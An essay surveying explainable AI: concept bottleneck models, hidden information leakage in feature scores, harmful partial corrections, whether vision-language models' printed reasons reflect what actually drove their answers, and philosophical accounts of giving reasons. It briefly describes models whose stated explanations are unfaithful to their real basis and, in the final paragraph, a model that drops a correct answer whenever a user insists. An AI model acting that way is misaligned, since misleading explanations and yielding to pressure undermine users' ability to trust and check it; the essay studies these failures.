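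Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation "introspective" if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a "post-hoc rationalisation" if it comes from another system or from observing the process from outside. They point out that any number of explanations fit a given decision, but only one matches how the system reached it, and users may not be able to tell which kind they have. If a service robot does something surprising, a plausible explanation that its owner understands may be more useful to her than the true one, but an accident investigator needs the true one.

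An explanation made after the classifier has answered can still be accurate. When Lapuschkin and colleagues deleted the tag from a horse photograph, the label changed, which showed them that the older classifier had relied on the tag. But the classifier itself made no use of this finding. An explanation is the classifier's own reason only if the answer depends on it.

Users can often manage without either sort. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) borrow Wittgenstein's point that a tool needs no justification as long as its use is justified. A good record of correct answers would justify using the garden camera. The team also warns that a misleading explanation can make an unfair system look fair.

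### Scoring the features before deciding

Building reasons into a network is one way to make its answers depend on them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues describe networks that first score features people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose a category from those scores alone. Training requires pictures that people have labelled with both the features and the category.

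Suppose a cat-and-dog network of this kind scores long whiskers ($w$), slit pupils ($u$) and floppy ears ($f$) from 0 to 1, and its final part computes a single raw score for "cat":

$$s = 2w + 3u - 4f - 1$$

For the tabby on the windowsill, the network gives 0.9 for whiskers, 0.8 for slit pupils and 0.1 for floppy ears. The raw score is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.8, which the formula for a yes-or-no output turns into 94 per cent for "cat". In another photograph, one of the tabby's ears is squashed against a cushion, and the network gives 0.9 for floppy ears. The raw score falls to −0.4 and "cat" gets 40 per cent, so the answer is "dog". A user can see from the three scores what went wrong. If the user changes the score for floppy ears to 0, "cat" rises to 96 per cent.

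Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, with ten features such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 features. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network was right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.1 per cent for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together and 76.0 per cent for one whose parts were trained separately. The bottleneck models scored about 97 per cent of the bird features correctly. Simple detectors, like those behind concept activation vectors, scored about 91 per cent correctly when used to find the features in the ordinary network.

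The 97 per cent figure is somewhat suspect, though. The bird labels were unreliable, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If most crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it, even one photographed with its wings out of sight. A network could therefore learn to recognize the crow first and then score its wings as black because crows' wings are, although it was supposed to use the features to identify the species. The X-rays don't have this problem, since each had its own feature labels.

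### What a score can hide

Even a correct score may contain more information than its name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this using handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed. One network scored each digit for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Since the true answer to both questions was always no, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

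A score also reflects how close a picture comes to having the feature. A 9 might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.001. A person would read both as "no", but a network can use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. In the cat-and-dog network, the whiskers score might be slightly higher for animals on sofas than for animals on lawns. If the final part of the network gave this small difference enough weight, it would sort by furniture, while the user would see only that the animal had whiskers.

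Leakage does more harm when the features leave out something important. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the features. Training may then encode information about the spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would unknowingly change the model's information about the spread too.

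Leakage is also easy to miss because it doesn't directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, and may even improve the answers.

Rounding every score to yes or no doesn't reliably prevent leakage by itself. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together capture a surprising amount about a picture, much as the answers in a game of twenty questions can together identify an object. Parisini and colleagues treat a model as free of leakage if it rounds its scores and its two parts were trained separately. The final part of such a model learns from people's feature labels, so it has no chance to learn a code hidden in the network's scores.

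### Attempts at repair

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each score to contain information about its feature but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They added a penalty for any information in a score that can't be predicted from the true feature label, and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about properties that mattered to the task but weren't on the list of features. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn scenes, the strongest penalty cut this figure from 18.1 per cent to zero, but accuracy at naming the shape fell from 100 per cent to about 30. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the figure fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent.

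Almudévar and colleagues say that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because the earlier success depended on information outside the named features. That's fair, and it means the old model's stated reasons never fully accounted for its answers. But the repair worked completely only on artificial pictures, and few people would want to use the resulting model.

Other researchers have tried gentler methods. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that penalising hidden information about the answer also reduces the information each score carries about the others. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of features with a tree of small decisions, each using only a few of them. Low leakage isn't always a good sign, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost none in one design because that design predicts the label directly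 from the image, without using the features.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks it is a mistake to try to remove all leakage, because lists of features are nearly always incomplete. When he reduced the bird task to 22 features, a strict bottleneck model was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units beside the features was right 73.3 per cent. He trained the second model to give the right answer when someone had corrected all its feature scores, and correcting them did improve its answers. He also compared the five inputs each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the strict model shared.

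Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses the features much as the strict one does. The five largest weights are weak evidence for this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model is 26 points more accurate than the strict one with the same 22 named features, so for many birds those features can't be the whole reason for the answer. He accepts that such explanations are partial and replies that experts' explanations often are too. A birdwatcher who mentions only the hooked beak may also have noticed how the bird sat. This is a good defence of the model as a tool, but he can no longer claim that the user can see everything the answer depends on.

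Corrections can also make the result worse. Suppose the tabby's pupils are round because the light is dim, but the network gives 0.9 for slit pupils. It also gives 0.7 for floppy ears, which she doesn't have, and still gives 0.9 for whiskers.

| | Slit pupils | Floppy ears | Raw score | Share for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own scores | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Pupils corrected | 0 | 0.7 | −2.0 | 12% |
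| Both corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

The two mistakes had cancelled out, so a user who corrects only the pupils turns a right answer into a wrong one. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study this kind of harm, averaged over many pictures, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They point out that a model may have hundreds of features and nobody will check them all. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the team, had trained his models to do well once every score was correct, but the team found that this doesn't reliably protect users who correct only a few. They combine this training with a penalty for any correction along the way that makes the answer worse, and report that the combination makes harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging.

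### Reasons in sentences

A vision-language model that generates text can explain its answers without a fixed list of features. Given the windowsill photograph, it might write that the animal is a cat because it has whiskers and slit pupils. That sentence can be true, and useful to someone checking the answer, even if neither feature affected the model's answer. Texts about cats often mention whiskers, so the model could produce the word without having detected any in the photograph.

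Fisher raises a similar worry in *Distinctively Human* about chatbots that give advice on planting lavender. She suggests that their sentences express facts because people's writing does, and that the chatbots needn't be recalling any facts themselves. A model that accepts photographs has more than text to go on, but the reason it gives could still come from its training text rather than the photograph.

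Engineers can test this by editing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses. If someone paints round pupils on the tabby and the model still prints "slit pupils", the reason didn't come from her eyes. If removing the sofa changes the answer to "dog", and the model's reasons didn't include the sofa, they left out something that affected the answer. The test has to measure changes in the probability of "cat" as well as in the answer, because a cat with strange pupils is still recognizably a cat.

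If the model prints "cat" before the reason, the reason comes too late to affect the answer, like the heat map. If it prints the reason first, those words become part of the input from which it computes the answer, so they can affect it. An engineer could test whether they do by replacing them with "floppy ears and round pupils" and letting the model continue. If it still answers "cat", the printed reason might have no effect on the answer, or the picture might plainly contradict the new reason. Repeating the test with a blurred photograph, which gives the model less information about the animal, would help to distinguish these explanations.

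Talking about pictures is also a different skill from sorting them. In Volkov and colleagues' audit of ImageNet, GPT-5.4 was well behind EVA-02 even on the corrected labels. These are separate systems with different training, so the gap doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 loses information between receiving a picture and printing a name. Engineers can test a particular model for such a loss by training a simple classifier on the numbers that its image encoder, the part that processes the picture, computes for each photograph. They then compare the classifier's answers with the model's printed ones. If the simple classifier does better, the encoder separates categories that the model confuses in its written answers, and the model's stated reasons may leave out the features that separate them.

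### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

When people give a good definition of something, others usually assume that they can apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this assumption holds for language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

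The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined a concept. If the definition was correct, the model then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples of its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They also misjudged about 27 in every 100 examples, which the team reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1.

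The researchers take this as a sign that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, and they assume that a person who can define a concept properly can also use it. Ryle's example of a chess pupil who memorized every tip and still played badly casts doubt on that assumption. Similarly, many students can define the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a story about a marriage. The study gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but it didn't give people the same tests, so it can't show how much worse the models did. The models it tested are also old now.

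All the tests used text, so they don't measure how often models fail on images. They do show that a system can make a correct general statement and still often misapply it. A model that can write an excellent explanation of how cats differ from foxes might still label a photo of a fox in a garden "cat".

### Whether these systems give and respond to reasons

Sellars and Brandom hold that a knower must be able to give reasons and respond to them. Unlike Brandom's parrot, the bottleneck model partly meets this requirement. Its answer depends on states that people can read as reasons, and when a user objects that the ears aren't floppy, the answer changes in the right direction.

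But the model accepts any correction, even a wrong one. If a user sets a spaniel's slit-pupil score to 1, the model recalculates as it would for a correct score and has no way to challenge the change. The correction also doesn't carry over to the next photograph. In effect, the user is operating the model's last step herself. The named features are used only to choose between "cat" and "dog", so "whiskers" has no meaning in the model beyond its place in one sum.

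A model that can converse does better on most of these points. It can defend "cat", conclude that the animal isn't a fox, and withdraw the answer if the householder mentions a bushy tail. Someone judging by the conversation alone could reasonably say that it gives and responds to reasons. But the reasons it prints may not be connected with how it sorts pictures. Similarly, a man who chooses his bets by the jockeys' colours, but talks well about the horses' form when asked, gives reasons that aren't his reasons for betting.

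People aren't always better informed about themselves, though. Sheh and Monteath note that people make many decisions without conscious thought, so they often work out their explanations afterwards too. If a reason has to report accurately what caused a judgment, the reasons people give for many ordinary judgments wouldn't count.

### Recognizing a face

Faces show most clearly that people can recognize something without being able to state the features they rely on. A woman who sees her brother on a crowded platform knows at once that it's him. If asked how she can tell, she might mention his nose, but thousands of men have a nose like that, and she couldn't pick him out from her own description. She still knows it's her brother, so it would be unfair to require a classifier to state the features it relies on before crediting it with knowledge.

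This doesn't refute Brandom, who already allows that the chick sorter may know without being able to say how she tells. Sellars could add that the woman does have a reason, which is that she has known her brother all her life and doesn't mistake him for other people. That reason concerns her reliability rather than his facial features, and a printed list of features wouldn't improve it. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is a record of how often it has been right on similar pictures, which its users usually have but a plain classifier doesn't.

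The woman can also respond to objections. If a friend says that her brother is in Lisbon this week, she will look again and may decide that she was wrong. If the friend says that it can't be him because he never wears a hat, she'll probably dismiss the objection. This ability seems worth asking for in anything that people rely on for more than a quick label, whether or not knowledge requires it. Engineers can test for it in a talking model by objecting to both its correct and its wrong answers, with good reasons and bad ones. If the model gives up "cat" whenever the householder insists that the animal is a fox, it is agreeing with her regardless of her reasons.
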